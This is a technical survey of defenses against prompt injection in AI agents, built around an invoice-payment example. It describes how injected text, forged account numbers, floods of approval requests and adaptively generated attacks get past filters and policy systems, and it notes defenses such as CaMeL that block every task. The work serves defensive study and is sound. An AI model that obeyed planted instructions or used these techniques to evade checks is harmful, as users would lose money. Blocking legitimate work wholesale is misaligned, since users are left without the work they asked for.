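They also say that ceLLMate blocks branch steering because it never relies on what the screen shows to interpret an action. It should stop a false notice from causing a request that the policy forbids. But it doesn't track whether untrusted data influenced a permitted request, so if the policy limits only the amount, a £320 payment to a thief's account passes.

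### Labels from the page's structure

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense from UC Berkeley that works out labels from the page itself and needs no sitemap or other help from a site's developers.

A web page is a tree of nested elements, such as a button inside a form inside the page's main section. For each button, link or text box, a model reads only the user's task and the chain of elements from the top of the page down to that item, then decides whether the task needs the item. On the bank's page, the chain to "Change my address" would not normally pass through the list of past payments. An instruction hidden in a payment reference therefore can't influence that decision, and the agent can't use the button.

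Sometimes outsiders' text is part of the chain. Prismata therefore also labels the chain one level at a time, starting from the top, and settles each label before the model reads the next level. A heading such as "Reviews" marks everything below it as written by users, and no element can have more trust than the one that contains it. Software removes outsiders' text if the task doesn't need it and otherwise lets the agent read it but not click on it. Each item receives the stricter of the two decisions:

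cap(e) = min(cap_gate(e), cap_structure(e)),

where *e* is the item, cap_gate is what the first decision allows the agent to do with it, and cap_structure is what its position in the page allows.

The design depends on outsiders' text rarely appearing above something the agent can use. Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 pieces of outsiders' content on 5,664 saved pages. Only 1,086 contained something clickable or fillable, and all but 94 of those had a warning sign first, such as a heading. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links, and following a link shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. Language models did the labeling, so these counts depend on their accuracy.

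In tests with GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, three kinds of malicious pop-up succeeded 85.5% of the time on average without Prismata and 0.7% with it. With no attack present, the agent completed 29.9% of tasks without Prismata and 26.6% with it. This loss is small, but few tasks need a pop-up, so removing pop-ups rarely interferes with the task. The WASP attacks provide little evidence about the defense, because only one of 42 succeeded even without it.

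Villa and colleagues also had an expert label 20 pages by hand. The expert agreed with 98.69% of GPT-5.4-nano's decisions to leave an element available to the agent. The researchers point out that one mistake on an important button could still let an attack through.

Some researchers argue that planning in advance, as CaMeL does, can't work on the web until something separates a site's structure from text written by outsiders. CaMeL-NOVA shows that a planner can predict enough screens to complete some tasks, but without label policies it can't distinguish a bank's button from an advertisement.

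Prismata reads only text, so it doesn't cover the altered advertisement. Villa and colleagues suggest that its labels could also apply to areas of a screenshot, which would let software blank out an advertisement before the model sees the picture, but they didn't build this. Prismata also doesn't cover attacks that use only what the task allows, so Acme's £499 bill would still get through.

### Labels from the site's owner

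SPIDES, which shares several designers with FIDES, has website owners label the parts of their pages. The bank could mark payment references as untrusted, and the balance as readable only by the user and the bank. The user lists the sites she trusts, and the software treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public. Like FIDES, it hides restricted text from the agent behind variable names.

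Since a click on a trusted site might act on the user's account, the software allows it only if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent's decision. In the invoice job, a quarantined model can extract the amount from an email, but SPIDES doesn't let that model's answer go straight into a form. The agent has to read the amount first, and from then on the user must approve every click on the bank's site.

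Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 invented websites with 56 honest tasks and 56 attacks. They let the attacker choose the model's output whenever the model had read untrusted text, which is a harsher test than planting instructions that the model might not follow. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five frontier models. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data moves between sites. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the honest tasks, depending on the model, with an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

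The 0% result assumes correct labels and a user who never approves a harmful request. On a site the user trusts, an element without a label counts as trusted and public, as unlabeled tools do in Microsoft's release of FIDES. If a bank forgot to label payment references, a thief could send the user a penny with an instruction in the reference, and the agent would treat it as the bank's own text. SPIDES also identifies readers by website rather than by person, so it can't always distinguish between two recipients on the same site.

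### Programs without web pages

SPIDES and Prismata both need a web page's structure, and the tested versions give the agent text instead of screenshots. Software can list the elements of some desktop programs, but a scanned invoice or a remote desktop window may be available only as pixels.

ceLLMate assumes that the agent stays inside web pages and can't open local files or change the browser's settings. Zingrillo and colleagues likewise place actions that send no web request outside COBRA's web checks. An agent that deletes a folder, edits a document or changes a setting on the user's computer may send none.

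For example, the user might keep her suppliers' bank details in a spreadsheet on her computer, and the agent might update it from a scanned letter that appears to come from Acme. This puts the thief's account number in the spreadsheet without any web request. The next month, the agent takes Acme's account number from the spreadsheet, which the user labeled trusted, and pays the thief through the bank's website. Neither a limit on the amount nor a rule requiring a trusted account number would stop the payment.

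## Blocking the agent: denial of service

A forged account number in a trusted spreadsheet gets a thief past the payment rule. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's business can instead give the system a reason to stop. Suppose she asks the agent to pay all of Acme's bills under £500, and the planner writes a loop:

```
for mail in search_email("Acme invoice"):
    invoice = quarantined("get amount", mail, returns={amount: number})
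    if invoice.amount < 500:
        pay(account=payee("Acme"), amount=invoice.amount)
```

A stranger sends her an email titled "Acme invoice" with no amount in it. If the search lists the newest email first, the quarantined model reads this one and can't return a number, so the interpreter raises an error and the program ends without paying anything. The stranger can repeat this with another email tomorrow. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, calls attacks that leave the user's task incomplete or wrong "task disrupting" and notes that disruption may be the attacker's only goal.

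### Why the guarantees don't cover it

The formal guarantees limit what untrusted data can cause, but they don't ensure that the task finishes, so an agent that refused every request would satisfy all of them. An agent that stops halfway still has control-flow integrity because it hasn't deviated from its plan, and an agent that makes no calls can't copy a secret anywhere. Nearly all the proofs leave out whether a program finishes, although noninterference, read literally, would forbid a stranger's email from stopping a payment.

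Most designers leave denial of service out of scope. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which combines fixed rules with human approval, explicitly excludes it. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* found that none of the 41 defenses it examined protects availability, although earlier attacks had trapped agents in endless loops.

CaMeLoT is a partial exception because it can require every path through a plan to eventually reach a given call, written AF(call). To test this, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven faulty versions of a plan for handling a security alert, including a "suppression attack" in which the agent never isolates the infected computer. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers expected this result because they had chosen rules that CaMeL can't naturally express.

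CaMeLoT checks the plan before the run, which doesn't help with the odd email. The user wants a payment only if a bill is under £500, so the formula can require only that payment stays possible after the search:

AG(call_search_email ⇒ EF(call_pay)),

where EF means "eventually, on some path". The loop above satisfies it. CaMeLoT's model of a program covers calls, assignments, branches and loops but not errors, so the checker would accept the plan and the stranger's email would still stop it.

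### Contaminated values, retries and changed descriptions

An attacker can also stop a task without causing an error, by contaminating a value that the task needs. Suppose the mailbox tool treats an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and Acme copies the accountant on its bills. The accountant may then read a summary of those bills. But if a stranger's email is among the search results and one quarantined call summarizes them all, only someone permitted to read every email may read the summary. The user is the only such person, so `send_email` can't send the summary to the accountant. In FIDES, if the planner inspects the stranger's email, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and later payments fail the strict policy.

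Code that discards mail from unknown senders before any model reads it would stop both attacks and the odd email in the loop. Reading each email in a separate call also helps, because a bad email then contaminates only its own result.

Systems handle errors differently. CapLite stops all remaining writes after the first denial, confirmation request or tool error. COBRA retries the quarantined model if its answer has the wrong format, and raises an error if that fails. CaMeL asks its planner for a new program after an error, up to ten in total, but the tenth may fail on the same email as the first. If the program pays bills in a loop, restarting the loop may also pay the earlier bills twice.

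An agent that plans one step at a time can get stuck when the policy refuses an action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a study of agents built on FIDES and similar designs, the agent repeatedly attempted refused actions in most failed runs. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares attacks that block an agent to denial of service on an operating system without resource limits, and adds that they also cost money because tokens must be paid for.

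Pinned tool descriptions create another way to stop the agent. Zingrillo and colleagues state that a changed description halts COBRA before it takes any untrusted action. This protects against an operator who makes a tool hostile after approval, but correcting a spelling mistake in the description also halts the agent. A hostile operator gains little from causing a halt, since he could switch off his server instead.

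The COBRA paper's appendix describes a different response for website descriptions. If a sitemap has changed, the agent continues without it, and COBRA limits only which sites the agent may contact. COBRA no longer checks what the agent does at each site, and those checks stopped 14 attacks in the WASP tests. Anyone who can alter the sitemap can therefore weaken the protection without stopping the agent.

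### Tiring the user into consent

A system can avoid some of these failures by asking the user instead of refusing, but an attacker can then wear her down with requests. Suppose a thief sends thirty fake Acme invoices and the program takes the account number from each email. Each one makes `pay` stop for approval, and so does Acme's genuine bill. If she stops reading the requests and approves the rest, she pays the thief. The strongest attacker in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* uses repeated approval requests, yet the design trusts the approval channel.

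*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* calls this effect confirmation fatigue and cites earlier research on security prompts. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* warns that human approval "scales poorly, erodes vigilance". These warnings are based on research into other systems, and neither source measures how often users wrongly approve a request from a CaMeL or FIDES agent.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve everything as a formality, the agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest. It recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit proposals. It also recommends habituation testing, in which reviewers receive deliberately wrong proposals that the software blocks even if they approve them. The invoice software could occasionally show the user a payment with an altered account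 number and record whether she notices.

Even an attentive user may lack the facts she needs to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action itself may not contain them. "Pay Acme £480?" looks reasonable unless the request also shows that the agent paid the same bill last week.

COBRA asks the user for any missing security-critical value before the run, and attackers can't use untrusted content to trigger more questions after that. But the agent also can't ask for help if it encounters something the planner didn't expect.

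### Utility under attack

Researchers measure a protected agent's utility under attack, the percentage of the user's tasks it completes while an attack is present. The table gives this figure for three defenses.

| Defense | Test | Planning model | Utility under attack, no defense | Utility under attack, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COBRA | MCPTox, with attacks through MCP tools | GPT-5 | 100 | 79 |
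| CapLite | AgentDojo, with instructions in outside data | 15 open-weight models, mostly small | 50.2 | 29.0 |
| CaMeL | same as CapLite | same as CapLite | 50.2 | 27.2 |

The COBRA paper's introduction gives the figure of 79% across four published benchmarks, but its results section reports it only for MCPTox. The paper attributes the loss mainly to unsuitable or inefficient plans, not to the proxy blocking legitimate calls.

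We can't conclude from the table that COBRA keeps agents working better than CapLite or CaMeL, because the tests used different tasks, attacks and models. Even the undefended agents scored 100% in one test and 50.2% in the other. Relative to the undefended scores, CapLite keeps 58% of performance and CaMeL 54%, but this comparison is still unreliable because a small model that struggles to write a plan loses tasks for reasons unrelated to the attack. Xu and colleagues found that CaMeL's utility under attack ranged from 7.3% to 55.5% depending on the model, so the choice of model can matter more than the choice of defense.

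CapLite and CaMeL can be compared directly because Xu and colleagues ran them on the same models and tasks. Their average scores are close, but the results differ widely between models. CapLite did 21.3 percentage points better than CaMeL on Granite-4.2-8B, which rarely produced a working CaMeL program, and 13.5 points worse on Gemma-4-12B, which usually did. Both defenses scored slightly higher under attack (28.1% for CapLite and 24.9% for CaMeL) than without one. This is probably because the 949 attacked runs repeat some tasks more often than others, while the scores without an attack count each of the 97 tasks once.

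The attacks in these tests try to make the agent do something, such as send money. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent might do more damage, so the task-completion figures don't measure resistance to denial of service. They also don't account for the harm from successful attacks. On MCPTox, the undefended agent completed every task even though every attack succeeded.

Separating the models can improve availability. In tests of WASP's web attacks, injected instructions often confused an ordinary agent, and it failed the user's task. A protected agent called Prudentia, which hides that text from its planner, completed more tasks in seven of eight comparisons and the same number in the other. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 63.9% of the Reddit tasks and the ordinary agent completed 36.1%. But those tasks only involve posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the planner never needs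 the hidden text.

### When a model does the checking

Some defenses, including FlowSeal, use a language model to judge actions or content. In *From Shield to Target* (June 2026), Zhou, Wang and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 148 times in agents that rely on such checks.

A fixed rule is much harder to exhaust. Comparing the label on an account number with the label that `pay` requires takes the same few steps whatever the email contains, because the rule doesn't process the email's text. CaMeLoT's model checker does more work, but it finishes before the software opens the mailbox. A model-based check needs a time limit. When the limit passes, the software must either allow the action unchecked or block it, and an attacker who can cause the delay benefits either way.

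Fixed rules don't remove the problem entirely, because the quarantined model still has to read the email. That model also needs a limit on its time and output, but if it exceeds the limit, the program can safely treat the email as unreadable.

### Partial completion and time limits

The invoice loop doesn't have to fail as a whole. If the quarantined call returned a result marked "ok" or "error", the program could skip the bad email and continue:

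```
for mail in search_email("Acme invoice"):
    invoice = quarantined("get amount", mail, returns={amount: number})
    if invoice.status == "error":
        show_user("Skipped one email from", mail.sender)
    else:
        if invoice.amount < 500:
            pay(account=payee("Acme"), amount=invoice.amount)
```

The stranger now causes one notice instead of stopping every payment. Partial completion is riskier when later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the accountant's summary must not list a bill as paid if the payment failed. CapLite avoids that mistake by stopping at the first failure, but one refusal then cancels every later step. An outsider who sees which steps ran may also learn something from the refusal.

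A time limit on each email works better than one on the whole job. One slow email could use up a ten-minute limit on the job, but a one-minute limit on each email would stop it after a minute. A stranger could still send hundreds of emails, so the program should handle saved contacts first and cap the number it reads from anyone else.

### Fewer approval requests

Reducing the number of questions leaves the user more attention for each one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* proposes two measures of this. Let *v*(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that fail the policy and so need a person's approval. Then:

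- The approval load is the sum of *v*(τ) over the tasks the agent completes.
- TCR@*k* is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with *v*(τ) ≤ *k*.

The researchers argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based defenses. Those studies scored protected agents at TCR@0, with no approvals allowed, but let the undefended agent act freely, as if a person had approved every call. Many real agents ask for approval before each consequential action. When the undefended agent must do the same, it completes few tasks without approval, as the results with o3-mini on AgentDojo show.

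| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed with no approvals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asks when a call fails the policy | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1 |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1 |

Prudentia adds to FIDES a planner that knows the labels and policies, so it can look for a route that needs no approval. Before inspecting a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once, so that later calls based on it need no approval. If Acme sent a statement listing ten bills, she could endorse the statement instead of approving ten payments. With o4-mini, Prudentia had an approval load of 19.2 and completed 73.2% of tasks, compared with 36.8 and 75.7% for FIDES.

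Endorsement makes each answer riskier, however, because one careless approval could release ten payments to a thief. The researchers left out an equivalent for private data because whether to release it often depends on the situation. They also measured approvals without an attacker present and assumed that a person would correctly reject harmful requests. The results therefore show that tasks can need fewer questions when no one is attacking, but not how many questions an attacker could force the agent to ask.

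### A blocked task or a harmful one

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues informally that no fixed policy can prevent every attack that fakes the context of a request without also blocking some legitimate requests. For example, if Acme really changes banks, its notice may look exactly like a thief's. A policy with the same evidence in both cases must treat both notices the same way. Better evidence, such as a cryptographic proof of the sender's identity or a phone call to Acme, could distinguish them.

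*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model for deciding when a person should review an action. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, the expected cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*),

where *c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* measures how errors spread through later unreviewed actions. When *h* is greater than *c*, the cheapest choice is to review everything. If checking a payment takes £1 of the user's time and a fraudulent one would cost her £499, she should check every payment once more than about one bill in 500 is fraudulent.

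This is only an illustration. It assumes that the reviewer catches the problem every time, which fatigue makes less likely, and it ignores the harm from blocking a task. For the invoice job, that harm is usually small. A late payment might bring a fee, but the user may never recover money sent to a thief, so refusing is the better default.

The balance can reverse in other jobs. In Nikolaou and colleagues' example, a blocked agent leaves an infected computer connected to the network, which may be what the attacker wants. It would be safer there for the software to alert a person after a deadline than to refuse silently.

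Refusal can also cause harm in the invoice job if it pushes the user outside the system. After several failed runs, she may open her banking app and copy an account number from the email herself. The number carries no label there, so a thief might block the agent to make her do this.

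## What low attack rates on benchmarks show

An agent that stops before it acts can't carry out an attacker's instruction, so blocking a payment the user wanted can improve a defense's security score. Most of the near-zero attack rates that researchers report for CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems come from AgentDojo, so their value as evidence depends on what that benchmark contains.

### What AgentDojo counts

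The benchmark's paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), describes 629 security cases, each pairing one of the 97 tasks with an attacker's goal. Later versions of the benchmark have more than 900. The standard attack puts the goal inside a fixed message, written as if it came from the user, that tells the agent to carry out that goal first.

A score of zero means that these planted instructions did not make the agent achieve these goals. The paper calls its attacks relatively simple. The test does not cover most of the weaknesses in the invoice job.

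| Attack on the invoice job | Why the standard test misses it |
|---|---|
| The user pastes a false payment note into her request | the planted text is only in content that tools return |
| Acme bills £499 to stay under the limit | the agent pays Acme as planned and achieves no planted goal |
| An email gives a false account number and no instruction | the standard attack always contains an instruction |
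| Acme infers the user's balance from whether an email arrives | the scoring covers what the agent did, not what an observer could infer |
| A developer forgets to label the mailbox tool | Costa and colleagues assigned labels knowing which fields the attacks use |
| A stranger's odd email stops every payment | the attacks try to make the agent act, not to stop it |

A defense can therefore have a zero attack success rate on a benchmark and still have all six weaknesses. Attacks written for some of these weaknesses work, as STEER-Bench showed for false data and Choi and colleagues showed for forged records.

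### Defenses that looked strong until attackers adapted

Defenses that rely on model training or filtering also had near-zero attack rates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of them by repeatedly writing texts, scoring how well each worked, and writing new ones from the best. They automated this process in several ways and also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

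Two defenses that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's request allowed as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

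Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how it worked. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. With full knowledge, the attackers' search found text that told the model to behave harmlessly when summarizing, and the rate rose to 95%.

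The attackers in these tests had ample computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the detector's confidence score. Their success rates show that the defenses can be broken, but not how often an ordinary criminal would break them. None of the twelve defenses enforces a policy outside the model, as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent do, so the results don't show whether fixed rules hold up better.

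### An adaptive test of Progent

There is reason to expect fixed rules to resist attack better than filters. An attacker facing a fixed rule has to find a harmful action that the rule permits, whereas a filter fails when hostile text looks harmless. Progent is a mixed case because its software enforces a policy that a model writes and updates.

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues attacked that model. Their planted text presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already approved, to get the model to add it to the policy. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups with every attack goal and ran the study three times. The table gives average percentages.

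| Task group | Attacks succeeding, no defense | Attacks succeeding, Progent, standard attack | Attacks succeeding, Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Office work | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Progent clearly reduced the standard attack's success, but the adaptive result is much weaker evidence. With nine attack goals in banking and five in Slack, the rates correspond to 17 successful attacks with the standard wording and 13 with the adaptive wording across all three runs. The researchers suspect that making the text sound routine also made the agent less likely to obey it. They didn't try the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so it's unclear whether Progent stopped a strong attack or the attack was simply poor.

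The three runs gave similar results, but they repeated the same cases on one weak model with one attack template. The office tasks don't show whether the defense works, since the undefended agent resisted every attack there. The researchers didn't test attacks generated by optimization or attacks that use only actions the policy already allows. Their company builds security tools based on this kind of defense, though they say plainly that the result does not establish that Progent would withstand a serious attacker.

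Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Tasks that change during the run

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it sees data. A defense can therefore do well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its first plan and ignoring every outside instruction. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* similarly criticizes most benchmarks for leaving out tasks in which the agent is supposed to act on what it reads.

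AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. All of them require replanning, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the buyer to log in. Pairing the tasks with attack goals gives 560 cases. Task completion was measured in runs without an attack, and all results are percentages.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defense | Attacks succeeding, Progent | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
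|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 53.3 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 51.7 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks, so its perfect security score is nearly meaningless. Li and colleagues explain that a program written in advance can't handle tasks that change. The setup may also have contributed, because CaMeL needs policies written for each group of tasks and relies on asking the user for confirmation, which the researchers told agents not to do.

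AgentDyn changes the tasks but keeps AgentDojo's fixed attack message, and it acknowledges that its attacks are weak against the latest models. It is better evidence about the drawbacks of these defenses than about their security.

### Attacks generated for each defense

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, kept the tasks and goals of existing benchmarks and replaced the fixed wording with text tuned to each defended agent. The procedure is automatic:

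1. It starts from known attacks and counts how many user tasks each one hijacks.
2. A language model reads the ranked list, guesses what kind of defense is present and suggests why some texts failed.
3. The model writes a new text, the software tests it on the agent, and the result joins the list.
4. After six rounds, the best newly written text becomes the attack.

The attacker sees only the number of successes and doesn't know which defense is running. The researchers tested five models on 389 cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel groups. The table shows the range across the models in percent.

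| Defense | Standard attack succeeding | Generated attack succeeding | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3–58.6 | 1.8–52.4 | 63.2–89.5 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 0.8–28.0 | 33.3–47.4 |
| DRIFT | 0.3–3.9 | 1.0–9.0 | 45.6–66.7 |
| Progent | 0.0–8.2 | 0.5–7.7 | 57.9–78.9 |
| CaMeL | 0.0–1.8 | 0.0–1.8 | 26.3–52.6 |

PIGuard blocked every standard attack on every model but let through 28.0% of the generated ones on GPT-4o-mini. In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The standard attack addressed the AI directly, and PIGuard removed it. The generated attack read like part of the bill and gave a new account for the payee, so PIGuard let it through and the agent paid the attacker. The thief's false Acme invoice works the same way.

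Rewording the attacks changed CaMeL's attack rate by no more than 0.3 points on any model. Progent's rose on three models and fell on two, by at most 2.1 points. This is the best evidence so far that fixed rules outside the model hold up better than filters, because the same search that failed against CaMeL had broken PIGuard.

All of CaMeL's failures were in the travel group. That group contains the text-only attack described earlier, which CaMeL was not meant to stop, so some of the failures may not be due to its rules.

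Progent did worse on AgentDyn's tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, 12.7% of the generated attacks succeeded overall, and 28.5% succeeded in the daily-life tasks. The agent completed only 5% of those tasks when it was not under attack, so a defense can evidently block most useful work and still let attacks through. Ma and colleagues did not run CaMeL on AgentDyn's tasks.

An average attack success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, generated attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user specified everything, and in 31.1% where the user named the action but left details such as the amount to a document, as in the invoice job. The rate was 54.2% where the user left the action itself to the document, though there were only 24 such cases.

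The researchers call some of their rates lower bounds. To save money, they tuned the attacks on Progent and DRIFT against a different helper model from the one used in the final test. They also ran each test once and didn't count a known attack that worked better than the new text. Because the goals still came from the benchmarks, the search could find new wording but not new kinds of harm, such as a leak through a skipped branch.

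### Theorems, benchmark rates and adaptive tests

Claims about these defenses rest on three kinds of evidence, which fail in different ways.

A security theorem covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of. LLMbda's noninterference proof is an example, but it gives no protection when a developer assigns the wrong label.

A benchmark runs the actual software, so it can reveal faults that a proof about the design would miss. Choi and colleagues found the labeling bug in CaMeL by testing CaMeL itself. But its attack rate describes only the attacks in the benchmark.

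A high success rate for an adaptive attacker proves that the defense can be broken. A low rate may mean that the defense is strong or that the attacker was weak, so Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can at most fail to show that a defense is broken. A low rate is more convincing if the attacker knew the defense, had many attempts, and used a method that had broken other defenses.

### What zero successes can establish

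Suppose that each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If no attack succeeds in *n* attempts, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The table uses the exact formula instead of this approximation.

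| Result with no successful attack | Trials | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect score on AgentDojo's original cases | 629 | 0.5% |
| CaMeL on GPT-4o-mini, generated attacks | 389 | 0.8% |
| Fei and colleagues' gate for Progent | 40 | 7.2% |
| OMNI-Leak against agents that each use CaMeL | 5 | 45.1% |

These limits assume that the trials are independent random samples of the attacks the defense will face, but benchmark cases are not. AgentDojo's cases reuse one message and a few dozen goals, so if a model has learned to ignore that message, hundreds of cases add little information beyond the first few. Repeating cases doesn't add new attacks. Some trials may never test the defense. For example, planning first would have stopped two thirds of LLMbda's banking pairs anyway.

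PIGuard stopped all 389 standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, which by the formula puts their true success rate below 0.8%. That limit applies only to attacks like the standard ones, and an attacker can use a different kind. Generated attacks on the same 389 cases succeeded 109 times.

Attackers can also try repeatedly. If the true rate were 0.5% and the attempts were independent, someone who sent 100 emails would have a 39% chance of at least one success. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that automated attacks succeeded against GPT-5 about 5% of the time, but 30% with four attempts. Four attempts at an average of 5% could give at most 20%, so the two figures probably come from different versions of the attack, but the effect of repetition is still large.

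Repeating a failed attack gains an attacker nothing against a fixed rule. A rule that blocks untrusted account numbers blocks the hundredth email for the same reason as the first. But if there is a way around the rule, such as a tool that nobody labeled, it may work every time. The attacker has to find it only once, and a benchmark can run hundreds of cases without including it.
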